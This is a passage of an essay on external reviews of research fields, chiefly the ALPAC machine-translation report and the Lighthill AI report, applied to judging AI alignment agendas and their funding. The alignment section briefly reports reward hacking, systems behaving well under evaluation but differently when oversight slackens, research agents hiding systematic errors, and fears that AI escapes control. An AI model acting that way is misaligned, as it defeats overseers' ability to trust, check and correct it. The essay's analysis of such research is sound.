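# External reviews that changed research funding, and their lessons for judging AI alignment agendas

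## External reviews of research fields and the case of AI alignment

In an external review, a funder asks people who do not run a research field or programme to assess it. Governments, and more recently private foundations, order these reviews when they have to decide whether a disputed line of research deserves its funding. The two best-known examples are the ALPAC report of 1966, on machine translation in the United States, and the Lighthill report of 1973, on artificial intelligence in Britain. Funders now face the same decision about AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend.

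### How a field review differs from peer review

A review of a whole research field examines whether the field is worth pursuing, which specialists mostly take for granted when they review papers or grant proposals. Journal reviewers check whether a paper's methods support its claims, and grant reviewers judge whether one proposal deserves money more than the others. Many of these reviewers have spent their careers in the field.

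In *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that science would eventually demand more than society could allocate. Governments would then have to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography. He proposed two kinds of criteria for choosing. Internal criteria come from within a field and concern whether it is ripe for progress and its people are competent. External criteria concern why anyone else should pay for it, which Weinberg judged by the field's value to technology, to neighbouring sciences and to society.

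*Criteria for scientific choice I II* rates five fields, according to a reader's notes on the essays. It describes high-energy physics as having endless interesting problems and the best people, but rates it poorly on the grounds that it has little bearing on the rest of science and almost none on human welfare. Peer reviewers could have approved every paper in the field without that objection ever coming up.

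The US National Academies advise the federal government on science. Their report *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (National Academies, 1999) distinguishes three forms of expert review. In peer review, researchers from the field judge the quality of the work. In relevance review, potential users and experts from related fields join them to judge whether the work serves the funder's purpose. In benchmarking, an international panel compares a programme with the best of its kind elsewhere. A disputed field usually needs both peer review and relevance review, because the people who can tell whether its results are sound are not the only ones needed to judge how valuable sound results would be.

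### Why funders order one

Money is the most common reason. Nobody has to rank anything while budgets rise along with requests. Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, recalled that US federal spending on science was growing by roughly 20% a year in the mid-1960s, after the launch of Sputnik. The budget predictions in surveys of physics and astronomy from those years proved wildly unrealistic when the growth stopped at the end of the decade.

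D. Allan Bromley, a physicist who became science adviser to President George H. W. Bush, had enjoyed such surveys as a physicist. In the White House he found them less useful than he had hoped, because "enthusiastic proponents" had written them and everything in them sounded worthy of more money. His own committee had tried to do better in 1972 by ranking some 69 parts of physics. About 200 physicists took part, but he never claimed that the ranking was a consensus, and he reported from experience that ranking makes enemies. A funder who doubts a field's promises therefore has some reason to look outside the field for an assessment.

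Sometimes experts are already arguing in public, as physicists and chemists did over cold fusion in 1989 and neuroscientists did over the European Union's Human Brain Project in 2014. An official without the training to follow the dispute gains little by consulting another specialist, who has probably taken a side.

### Four questions and two kinds of error

Reviews of such different fields can be compared by asking the same four questions of each: who chose the reviewers and how, what evidence the reviewers weighed, what criterion they used to judge it, and what happened afterward to the funding and the people.

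Choosing reviewers is difficult because the people who know a field best usually work in it, which makes them less independent. The National Academies asked agencies to balance the most knowledgeable members against the most independent ones, which implies that these will often be different people. Panels also differ in the evidence they use. One reads published papers, another visits laboratories or asks for a demonstration, and a third counts costs, so each can miss what the others would have caught.

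The criterion often comes from the terms of reference, the written or spoken instructions on what reviewers should judge and by what standard. Funders find it natural to ask whether the research will soon produce something useful, or something cheaper than what exists. This is reasonable for applied work. If a government wants cheaper solar energy, it can track the cost of solar cells year by year. For basic research, the National Academies warned that judging by short-term relevance "would be extremely destructive to quality work" and proposed judging quality, relevance to the agency's mission and international standing instead.

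A funding cut that follows a critical report may have another cause. A 1993 law requires US agencies to evaluate their research every year. *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research* (2001), a National Academies review of the results, found that the agencies had not yet seen Congress use the evaluations to set their budgets.

A review can reject a line of research that would have paid off, which is a false negative, or endorse one that will not, which is a false positive. In the late 1930s the physicist Isidor Rabi was studying how beams of molecules behave in magnetic fields, and in 1949 Norman Ramsey improved the method. Atomic clocks and the Global Positioning System both depend on their work. If a panel in 1938 had cut Rabi's funding because he could not give a convincing use for his beams, it would have made a false negative. Giving the money to a rival technique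 that looked more useful but led nowhere would have added a false positive. The National Academies, which recounted this history, observed that yearly reviewers of the early work could have recognised its high quality but would have found no hint of satellite navigation.

False positives are easier to detect than false negatives. After a false positive, the funded work fails to produce the expected results. After a false negative, nobody does the work that would have exposed the mistake, unless another country or funder continues it. Even a false positive can be disputed. In the 1960s, Weinberg rated nuclear energy highly and thought that ten or fifteen years of effort could yield reactors able to draw on a practically unlimited supply of uranium and thorium. Such reactors still supply only a very small share of the world's electricity, but an advocate can always reply that they needed more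 money or time.

### AI alignment and its research agendas

Developers shape today's AI systems largely by rewarding the outputs people prefer. It is hard to tell from the outputs alone whether a system trained this way has taken on the intended goal or only learned to produce what earns approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes alignment as an open scientific problem with some promising research directions. Much of the field's technical programme goes back to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper set out five problems for study, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

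Researchers work on such problems through research agendas, which are connected sets of problems and methods that a group proposes to pursue over years. The agendas differ a good deal in what they would produce if they succeeded.

Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model works internally. Researchers look for the components inside a neural network that carry a concept or drive a behaviour, then alter them to see whether the output changes as predicted. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues that this provides causal evidence that methods working only on outputs cannot. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a wrong or incomplete interpretation of the model's workings could create false confidence in an unsafe model.

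Scalable oversight research studies how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Typical methods break a task that people cannot check into smaller ones that they can, or have AI systems check one another's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

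The mathematical theory of agents starts with idealised decision-makers rather than existing models. Researchers ask, for instance, what it means for an agent to have a goal, to reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or to accept correction from its makers when correction would interfere with its current aims. Their work produces definitions and theorems, and an outsider may struggle to say how any of them would change the training of an actual system.

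Researchers working on formal guarantees write a precise specification of safe behaviour and a model of the system's surroundings, then try to prove that the system will meet the specification in those surroundings. The proof covers only what the specification and the model include, so much of the difficulty is in writing them.

### Why these agendas are hard to judge

The systems of most concern may not exist yet. A reviewer of solar research can measure a solar cell, but a reviewer of alignment research must judge how well experiments on weaker models, or theorems about idealised ones, apply to those systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) counts this kind of inference, from results on a stand-in for alignment to a conclusion about alignment itself, among the hardest tasks to supervise. It also predicts that when AI agents do the research, their work will tend to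 look compelling while hiding systematic errors. It expects people to find these errors harder to spot than errors in human work, and a review panel would have the same difficulty.

Tests can mislead reviewers, since a system might behave well under evaluation and differently when oversight slackens. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists detecting such behaviour as largely unsolved, and notes that no standard benchmark yet measures alignment over tasks lasting hours or days. Reviewers in 2026 do have more evidence than their predecessors had. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing that year. An agenda can try to explain or prevent such failures, although success would not prove that a method will work on much stronger systems.

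Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds no definition of alignment that is both mathematically precise and usable for systems that act over many steps. *Mind the Gap!* contrasts the views of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher, argues that superintelligent AI could turn out very well or catastrophically, and that alignment research must therefore come first. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. Other researchers prefer to assume that a system is untrustworthy and build constraints around it, an approach known as AI control. A 2026 paper is titled *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.

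These differences would affect reviewers' judgments. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view has little reason to value a better way of supervising current models, however well the experiments went. Someone who expects AI to develop gradually, with its faults becoming visible along the way, may see no need for a theory of ideal agents. Even if both reviewed the work honestly and competently, the funder would learn mainly which view of AI each reviewer held.

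Finally, the field is so small that most people qualified to judge it have something at stake. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small public grants, shows how people's roles overlap. Lowe Lundin heads one fund and evaluates proposals for another. JueYan Zhang runs a fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares evaluate proposals for a new joint fund, and both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which long pursued its own research agenda. These overlaps are not improper, and the people involved know the work. Being small can even help a field. Bromley thought astronomers agreed on clear priorities partly because there were fewer of them than physicists. But a funder who wants reviewers with knowledge of alignment and no ties to it will have few to choose from. Adding users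 of the research to the panel, as the National Academies advised, brings in the AI companies, which have their own stake in the verdict.

### Who pays, and why governments are taking an interest

Private philanthropy pays for much of this research outside the AI companies. By far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its September 2026 article *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund's estimates for thirteen funders in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with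 some money counted twice, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. All these sums cover more than alignment in the strict sense.

Public money is growing too. Britain's October 2026 budget included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies ways to reduce their risks. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Manifund, the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

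The British government has explained its reasons publicly. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced that he would put human control of AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He was also responding to a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, which he believed AI tools had enabled. His speech drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which The Straits Times quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute wrote that it was highly uncertain, but that on the current course AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee them. It said current safety techniques had "significant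 limitations" and that it knew of no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

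## ALPAC and American machine translation, 1964–1966

By 1963 three US agencies, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, had been funding machine translation research for about ten years. Most of the work aimed to translate Russian scientific writing into English. The agencies formed a joint group to coordinate it, and the group soon decided it needed outside advice. In October 1963 the Foundation's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to set up a committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964, and the Academy published the committee's report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966. The committee found that nobody had produced useful machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and that the government had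 no pressing need for it.

### The members and the witnesses

The chairman, John Pierce, was a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, Liberman credits Pierce with supervising both the team that developed the transistor and the building of the first communications satellites. Few funders would have disputed his judgment on engineering. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll and the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, both of Harvard; David Hays of the RAND Corporation; the computer scientist Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology; and the linguist Charles Hockett of Cornell. Hockett resigned in December 1964, and Eric Hamp, a linguist at Chicago, replaced him.

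Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation but had lost faith in it by the time the committee met, according to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*. Hays had led RAND's translation group. Hirst recounts in *Computational Linguistics* that Hays complained as early as 1960 of "fretting under the MT label" and thought translation was probably one of the least important things a computer could do with language. In 1962 Hays coined the name "computational linguistics" for the wider field he preferred. The two men gave the committee real knowledge of machine translation, but no member was still an active translation researcher, and Hays had a stake in the field that the report would recommend.

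Seventeen witnesses appeared at four sessions between June 1964 and March 1965. Most of one session went to translators and people who sold translations. The machine translation researchers came from the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, Itek and the University of Texas. Nobody came from Georgetown University, whose project was one of the first in the country. Winfred Lehmann, who led the Texas project, wrote decades later (quoted by Hirst) that his presentation had been pointless and that he could not forget "the sneer on Pierce's face". He misremembered the session as taking place in March 1964, before the committee existed. The report lists his appearance a year later.

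Pierce told the Academy's president in August 1965 that the evidence had "led us all to the same conclusions". Hays later claimed to have dissented, but the published report contains no dissent, and Pierce was drawing on text Hays had written for it.

### Practical payoff as the standard

Haworth had asked for advice on research and development in mechanical translation generally but had not specified a standard for judging the work, so the committee set its own. It held that an agency could justify supporting such research if the work belonged to an intellectually challenging field broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or if it held "a clear promise of effecting early cost reductions", substantially improving performance or meeting an operational need. The committee decided that the agencies had funded most of the work for the second, practical reason, and it judged machine translation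 by that standard.

That was a reasonable reading of how researchers had promoted the work. Even R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, admitted that exaggerated claims had turned many people against the idea. But the two grounds hardly covered research with a practical aim that might take twenty years to reach. Victor Yngve, who ran the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's translation project, described his work in roughly those terms. He wrote to Pierce that machine translation served no useful purpose without human editing, and that with editing it was slow and probably uneconomical. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but he said researchers lacked some of the basic knowledge it required and it was "anybody's guess" how soon they would have it. The committee printed his letter and agreed that people like him should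 continue, though only "in the name of science".

The practical standard also gave the committee a baseline, the human translator. To judge whether machines could translate better or more cheaply, the committee had to find out how well people were already doing it, and the first eighteen pages of its report are about human translation.

### Human translators as the baseline

The committee estimated that the government spent about $13 million a year on translation and the whole country about $22 million, with fewer than 5,000 people translating full-time or part-time. It found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that contracted translation out to specialists working at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The US Employment Service had 523 translators registered in Washington and no current request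 for a full-time one. The committee followed up with 45 information offices that had complained of too few translators, and 25 replied. Nine clearly confirmed the complaint, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. The committee saw no reason for the government to spend large sums mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry".

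ALPAC then compared prices. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio ran about 100,000 Russian words a day through a translation machine and had people correct the output, a step called post-editing. This cost $36 per thousand Russian words, against $40 for the division's own human translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per thousand English words. The service was also quicker, promising 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force system took 109 days on average. ALPAC said that the service could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, but this compared a price per English word with a price per Russian word. A thousand Russian words make about 1,350 English ones, so the service's price was $21.60 per thousand Russian words, or 60% of the Air Force's figure. The gap would have been somewhat wider if the Air Force's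 figure had included overheads, as the service's did.

Quality was harder to compare. The committee sent five translations from each source to six science editors and the owner of a translation agency, who ranked them by how well they read. The Joint Publications Research Service scored 2,350 points and the Air Force 1,500, but Carroll found that the difference was not statistically significant. One of the five Air Force documents was an unedited human draft rather than machine output, and nearly every judge ranked it last. Without it, the Air Force average rises from 300 points per document to 355, compared with 470 for the Joint Publications Research Service. The report's main text states that the judges preferred the human service but mentions neither problem.

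### Carroll's experiment

Carroll's own study was much more careful. The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so he set out to build one. He took six English translations of passages from a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*, three made by people and three by machines. He drew 144 sentences at random from four passages and mixed the translations so that each rater saw every sentence once, in one of the six versions. Eighteen raters were Harvard undergraduates with a good grounding in science and no Russian. Another eighteen were English speakers who read scientific Russian well. All 36 trained for an hour and then rated sentences in three 90-minute sessions. They knew that machines had produced some of the sentences but not which ones.

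Each rater first scored a sentence for intelligibility on a scale from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). At 5, a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Carroll measured accuracy indirectly, by having the rater study the translation, then read the original, or a careful English version for those without Russian, and score how much it added. If it added a lot, the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

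The students gave the three human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36. The machine translations scored 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Every machine version was significantly worse than every human one. The order was almost exactly the same for accuracy scores and for the time raters took per sentence. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, and a human translation dictated quickly scored about as well as a carefully prepared published one.

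This is the strongest evidence in the report, though it has limits. All the sentences came from one book, and the raters read them out of order, without the context a scientist would have when reading a paper in his own field. Still, the gap was far too large for better test conditions to have closed it.

### The cost of the reader's time

Raw machine output was cheap, at $7.63 per thousand Russian words. It also took longer to read, and readers' time costs money. The committee put the two together in a formula. The saving from raw machine output is the price of human translation, minus the price of machine translation, minus the extra time that all the readers spend on it, valued at their hourly cost. It took an analyst's time to be worth $10 an hour. Good English took 0.08 hours per thousand words to read, and from Carroll's results the committee assumed that machine output took twice as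 long. For N readers, the saving in dollars per thousand words was therefore

21.60 − 7.63 − (10 × 0.08 × N).

The saving from using raw machine output disappears between 17 and 18 readers per translation, though Hutchins gives the threshold as 20. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations. Counting each copy as one reader, the committee calculated that an agency translating 11 million Russian words a year would lose about $1.26 million by relying on raw output.

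The result depends heavily on the doubled reading time, which is a poor figure for the purpose because Carroll's raters had timed themselves reading and scoring isolated sentences. The report also describes a test by the American Institutes for Research, which measured people's reading speed and comprehension on whole documents. Readers of raw machine output in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. If we put 21% into the committee's formula and change nothing else, the threshold rises to between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether "slower" refers to speed or to time. At 175 readers, machine output still loses, but the loss is more than four-fifths smaller than the one the committee published. The formula leaves out the cost of misunderstanding.

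### Post-editing and glossaries

Having people correct the machine output removed most of the reader's difficulty but raised the cost. To find out by how much, the committee sent two excerpts from *Machine and Thought* to working translators and language teachers. They translated one from scratch and post-edited a machine translation of the other. Of the 23 who replied, eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one rated it between easier and the same. The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks.

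Post-editing machine output slowed the fastest translators and sped up the slowest, which the averages obscure. The four fastest dropped from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4, while the four slowest rose from 5.3 to 8.5. The report gives the slow group's gain as 37%, but its own figures put it at about 60%. The committee left the difference between fast and slow translators out of the main text and quoted at length the physicist Robert Beyer, who had spent at least as much time editing as he would have spent translating. Hutchins complains, with some justification, that the report made an inconclusive study sound negative.

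The committee held a rival technology, computer-made glossaries for human translators, to a much lower standard than machine translation. The West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim used a computer to print a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in the order in which they occurred. In the agency's own trials, which involved four translators, those without the glossary needed 66% more time on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors. From these results and a similar estimate from a terminology office in Luxembourg, the committee guessed that glossaries might save half of a translator's salary. Its table of costs rated the quality of such work "excellent", though the committee acknowledged that it did not know what either system cost to run. Computer glossaries and term banks did later become standard tools for translators, but the committee had based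 its favourable judgement on the developers' own claims.

### The sample outputs and the draft of May 1965

For readers who distrusted statistics, the report printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One listed the experimental animals as "dogs, meeth, rats, sea SVINKI", garbling the word for mice and leaving half of the term for guinea pigs in Russian. The committee also printed sentences from a January 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and invited readers to notice that these older samples were more readable.

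Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program handled only a small set of sentences chosen for it, while the later systems were given an article that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental prototypes. The report did describe the early text as "simple, or selected", and used the comparison to argue that such demonstrations had been deceptively encouraging. The comparison is fair as a warning about demonstrations, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it to mean that ten years of research had made machine translation worse.

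Pierce dated an earlier draft, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, May 4, 1965. It already states the verdict in almost the same words as the final report: nobody had yet managed to translate general scientific writing by machine, and no success was "in immediate prospect". The draft introduces three paragraphs as typical of machine output, but in their place it has only a note to fill in recent examples. A second note calls for "good, early Georgetown results", so Pierce had planned the contrast between early and recent output before he had the samples.

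The draft shows that the printed samples were illustrations and played no part in the verdict. The comprehension test by the American Institutes for Research, dated eight weeks after the draft, cannot have played a part either. But the draft is not evidence that the committee made up its mind before hearing evidence. All four sessions were over by then, and Pierce's covering note describes the text as a revision that took account of the latest meeting. It already reports the post-editing study, the editors' rankings and the figures on the supply of translators.

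Some details changed between the draft and the final report. The draft says that post-editing took longer than translation, while the final report says it took as long. The description of human translation changed from "flourishing" to "capable", and the final report added the remark about a depressed industry. The estimate of government spending on machine translation and related work over ten years rose from about $15 million to $20 million. The report's appendix adds up to $19.8 million, but that includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself, about $35,000 for conferences, a British group's grants, and $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. Hutchins also suspects that much of the Air Force's share went on computer equipment, and estimates that American translation research received $12–13 million. The verdict does not depend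 on which figure is right, because on any of them the agencies had spent roughly as much as the government's translation bill for a year and had no system that could do without human editors.

### The objections of 1967

Officials who managed research for the government met in Washington on January 24, 1967 to discuss the damage from the ALPAC report. *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation* (Titus, 1967) reports that they denied there was any surplus of translators. They said the Air Force had advertised two posts nationwide and failed to fill them. The Employment Service's list of 523 translators in Washington included freelancers who could not take full-time work, immigrants on visitors' visas and bilingual people who had not been tested on technical documents. The Service had sought out translators that year, and when it stopped, the list shrank to a couple of dozen.

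This rules out the 523 as evidence, but it weakens the committee's larger claim less, because that claim rested mainly on the thousands of specialists under contract to the Joint Publications Research Service. The two sides were also partly describing the same situation. The committee had noted that government translators earned about $6,850 a year and government scientists about $9,000, so it is not surprising that an agency could buy technical translations by the page and still fail to hire a technical translator.

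The officials' other main complaint was that the data were old. The Air Force system had become fully operational in February 1964, and the committee judged it on figures and documents from that year and earlier. By the time the report came out, the evidence was two years old, and the officials said the system had improved steadily since. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer output.

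Georgetown's complaint was more serious. Macdonald told Nelson (1967), who covered the report for the journal *Science*, that his colleagues were "vehement" about it and that the committee had never discussed the subject with them. The witness list supports his account. The omission mattered because Georgetown's system was in daily use at places the committee had not studied. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, typists punched Russian papers onto cards and scientists received the computer's translation unedited. François Kertesz, who helped run the laboratory's information service, told Nelson that 16 to 20 scientists had used it regularly over two years and were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty." Machine translation there cost no less than human translation but was much faster.

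The committee had written that, as far as it could determine, there had been two attempts to give analysts raw output and neither had proved satisfactory. Oak Ridge was a small counterexample, and the committee would probably have learned of it from one conversation with Georgetown. It also exposed a weakness in how the committee thought about quality. A specialist who wants to know this week whether a Russian paper is worth his attention can tolerate prose that would score 5 on Carroll's scale. According to Hirst, Friedrich Krollmann, who helped develop the Mannheim glossary system that the committee had praised, likewise objected that the committee had badly underestimated the usefulness of rough translation.

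Other critics were angrier. Zbigniew Pankowicz, who directed the Air Force's translation research, accused the committee of being vindictive and of concealing evidence that did not suit it. The committee's sloppy handling of the editors' rankings gives his accusation some support, but the committee also published the appendices from which anyone can find its mistakes, which weakens the charge of concealment. Most of the critics also had projects to defend. Macdonald predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years if a group as advanced as his received $150,000 a year, but it took decades.

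### Page 34 and the Brooks letter

People still disagree about what the committee recommended. Hutchins lists nine proposals, all about making translation faster, cheaper and better, and concludes that the recommendations did not support any kind of language processing by computer. But Nelson, writing in 1967, quotes the committee as urging support for computational linguistics.

Page 34 of the report shows that Nelson is right. The committee recommends spending in two areas. The first is computational linguistics, which includes the study of grammar, meaning and sentence structure and even "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without." The second is the improvement of translation, and all nine proposals belong to it. The committee adds that agencies should support linguistics as science and should not judge it by any foreseeable contribution to practical translation. Pierce's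 draft of May 1965 contains the same recommendation, so the committee did not add it at the end to placate critics. Because linguistics was exempt from the practical test that machine translation had to pass, a translation researcher who was willing to call his work linguistics could in principle still apply.

Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the report, feared that agencies reading it by itself might end support for computational linguistics along with support for translation. He asked Pierce for a statement of what the field needed and included it in a covering letter dated July 27, 1966, printed at the front of the published report. Pierce proposed four or five research centres at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each, or about $2.5–3 million a year in all, mainly from the National Science Foundation. This was a large request, since the Foundation's grants for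 machine translation and related work in 1964 came to about $1.5 million. Brooks passed the proposal on without full backing, noting that his committee had not weighed it against the Foundation's other programmes.

The cut to machine translation is well documented, but it is unclear whether the compensating investment Pierce proposed ever came. The Foundation did act on the report. Titus wrote that by March 1967 its Office of Science Information Service had stopped all direct support for machine translation, and its Division of Social Sciences had taken over computational linguistics. That division renewed the University of Pennsylvania's project for two years and expected new applicants. Titus called this a boost for the field, but he reported no new budget and doubted that there were enough computational linguists to staff four or five large centres. Hutchins's history does not record an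 award on the scale Pierce proposed either.

### What happened to machine translation

Hutchins argues that ALPAC ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but shows that its effect was less sudden than is commonly believed. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Nelson also found that the agencies had already been growing more pessimistic for four or five years. Wayne State University kept its project until 1972, and Texas until 1975. The Air Force, which had supplied almost half of the money, told Titus that its programme had hardly changed. The Army noticed little effect, and the Navy was already under pressure from Congress to cut research of all kinds.

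The report hurt machine translation mainly by damaging the field's reputation. Defense officials spoke of "a climate of opinion" that made it hard to justify machine translation to their superiors. In 1968 the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics dropped "Machine Translation" from its name. According to Hutchins, an interest in the subject was almost shameful for years afterwards. Few of the people who held that opinion can have read the report closely, because the committee had conceded that a sudden success was possible, though very unlikely.

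The program that produced "meeth" on the page of bad samples came from Computer Concepts, a company owned by Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962. It was a forerunner of Systran, which the Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. Systran's output was rough for many years, but people used it anyway, as the scientists at Oak Ridge had done.

Much of what the committee found has held up. Hutchins, a critic of the report, agrees that the translations were poor, that the results did not appear to justify the spending, and that translators needed better tools and the field more basic research. His main criticism is that the report considered only American officials and scientists reading Russian and ignored what business and other countries might want. Its finding that machine translation was not needed was true, at most, for that group. Demand elsewhere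 turned out to be enormous, much of it from people who would never have hired a translator.

The committee was less accurate about how progress would come. It compared the new linguistics to particle physics and hoped that a deeper understanding of language would eventually help machines to assist translators. Machine translation later improved largely because engineers set linguistic theory aside. From 1972, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM worked on speech recognition by estimating probabilities from large collections of recordings and text. It later applied the same approach to translation, using the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. The approach drew on information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed at Bell Labs, where Pierce worked. It also needed computers and stores of digital text that nobody had in 1966, so a more favorable report would not necessarily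 have led to it much sooner.

### Common-task evaluation

In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition research, this time in his own letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that researchers in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures. He also wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Liberman believes the letter harmed speech recognition even more than ALPAC had harmed machine translation.

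Liberman also argues that it led indirectly to the method by which language technology recovered. Jelinek's group compared its programs on fixed sets of training and test data, using a score that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at the defence agency DARPA and made competing laboratories work the same way. Under this approach, called common-task evaluation, all the laboratories received the same data and took the same test, and DARPA fixed the measure of success in advance. Some researchers grumbled that it was like going back to kindergarten. But a sponsor could see whether the error rate had fallen from one test to the next, which made it much harder to win money through glamour or deceit, and the small gains added up over decades.

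Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, goes further, blaming the long gap in funding on Pierce's two interventions and arguing that no other kind of programme could have won support in America at the time. DARPA later extended the method to translation and other language problems. The method's need for shared data was also a reason for founding the Linguistic Data Consortium in 1992, as Cieri, Liberman, Cho and colleagues (2022) describe in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

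Liberman and Church both took part in this revival and may be inclined to give it a good origin story. Jelinek's group would have needed test scores to compare its statistical models even if Pierce had written nothing, so his scepticism does not explain the method itself. It more plausibly explains why DARPA imposed the method on everyone it funded, since the agency had to convince people who remembered the earlier promises. ALPAC also contributed, since the first of its nine proposals for improving translation was to develop practical methods of evaluating it. Carroll had already shown that careful scoring could distinguish human translations from machine translations, and one machine's output from another's. He suggested that researchers use his scale to measure how close machines came to human translators as the machines improved.

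## The Lighthill report and British artificial intelligence, 1971–1973

Five years after ALPAC, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council asked one man, James Lighthill, for an outside opinion on artificial intelligence. Lighthill was the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid dynamics, but he had never worked on AI. In July 1972 he reported that respectable work was being done where AI met industrial automation and the study of the brain. The work between those two areas, which most AI researchers considered the subject itself, was in his view failing. The council published his survey in April 1973 with replies from four scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), and about ten lean years for British AI followed.

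### Why the council wanted an outsider

The council was the main funder of scientific research in British universities, and it was receiving more and more applications for AI work. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10, the expensive American computer that most American AI researchers used.

The researchers at Edinburgh were also quarrelling. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, had persuaded the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins to leave Cambridge and join him there. Michie wanted to find principles for building intelligent robots, while the other two wanted computer models of human thought. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that they disagreed about the aims of AI from the outset. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, adds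 that they also argued about who should do the administration and who got time on the computers. Gregory left in 1970. News of the discord reached the council, which, by Howe's account, responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field.

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the council, wrote to Lighthill on September 20, 1971. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) concludes from Lighthill's papers that the council gave this apparently independent report a preliminary steer. Bushell calls the steer quite strong and thinks the council was worried about the cost of American computers.

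Flowers could have guessed how Lighthill would approach the review of artificial intelligence. In 1966 Lighthill had sat on a panel reviewing Culham Laboratory, Britain's centre for nuclear fusion research. He and Frank Jones, of the electronics company Mullard, wrote a minority report against the research, and no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity commercially.

The council already had a review of AI by people who knew computers, which its own Computing Science Committee had published in June 1972. That policy review singled out three subjects for more support, including machine intelligence. Michie later stressed that Lighthill's report was a private commission from the chairman, Flowers, who never formally put it to the full council. Officially, the council remained committed to the favourable review. But the committee's case was not strong. Longuet-Higgins complained that its panel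 had grouped an unlikely assortment of topics only because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought.

### Two months' work

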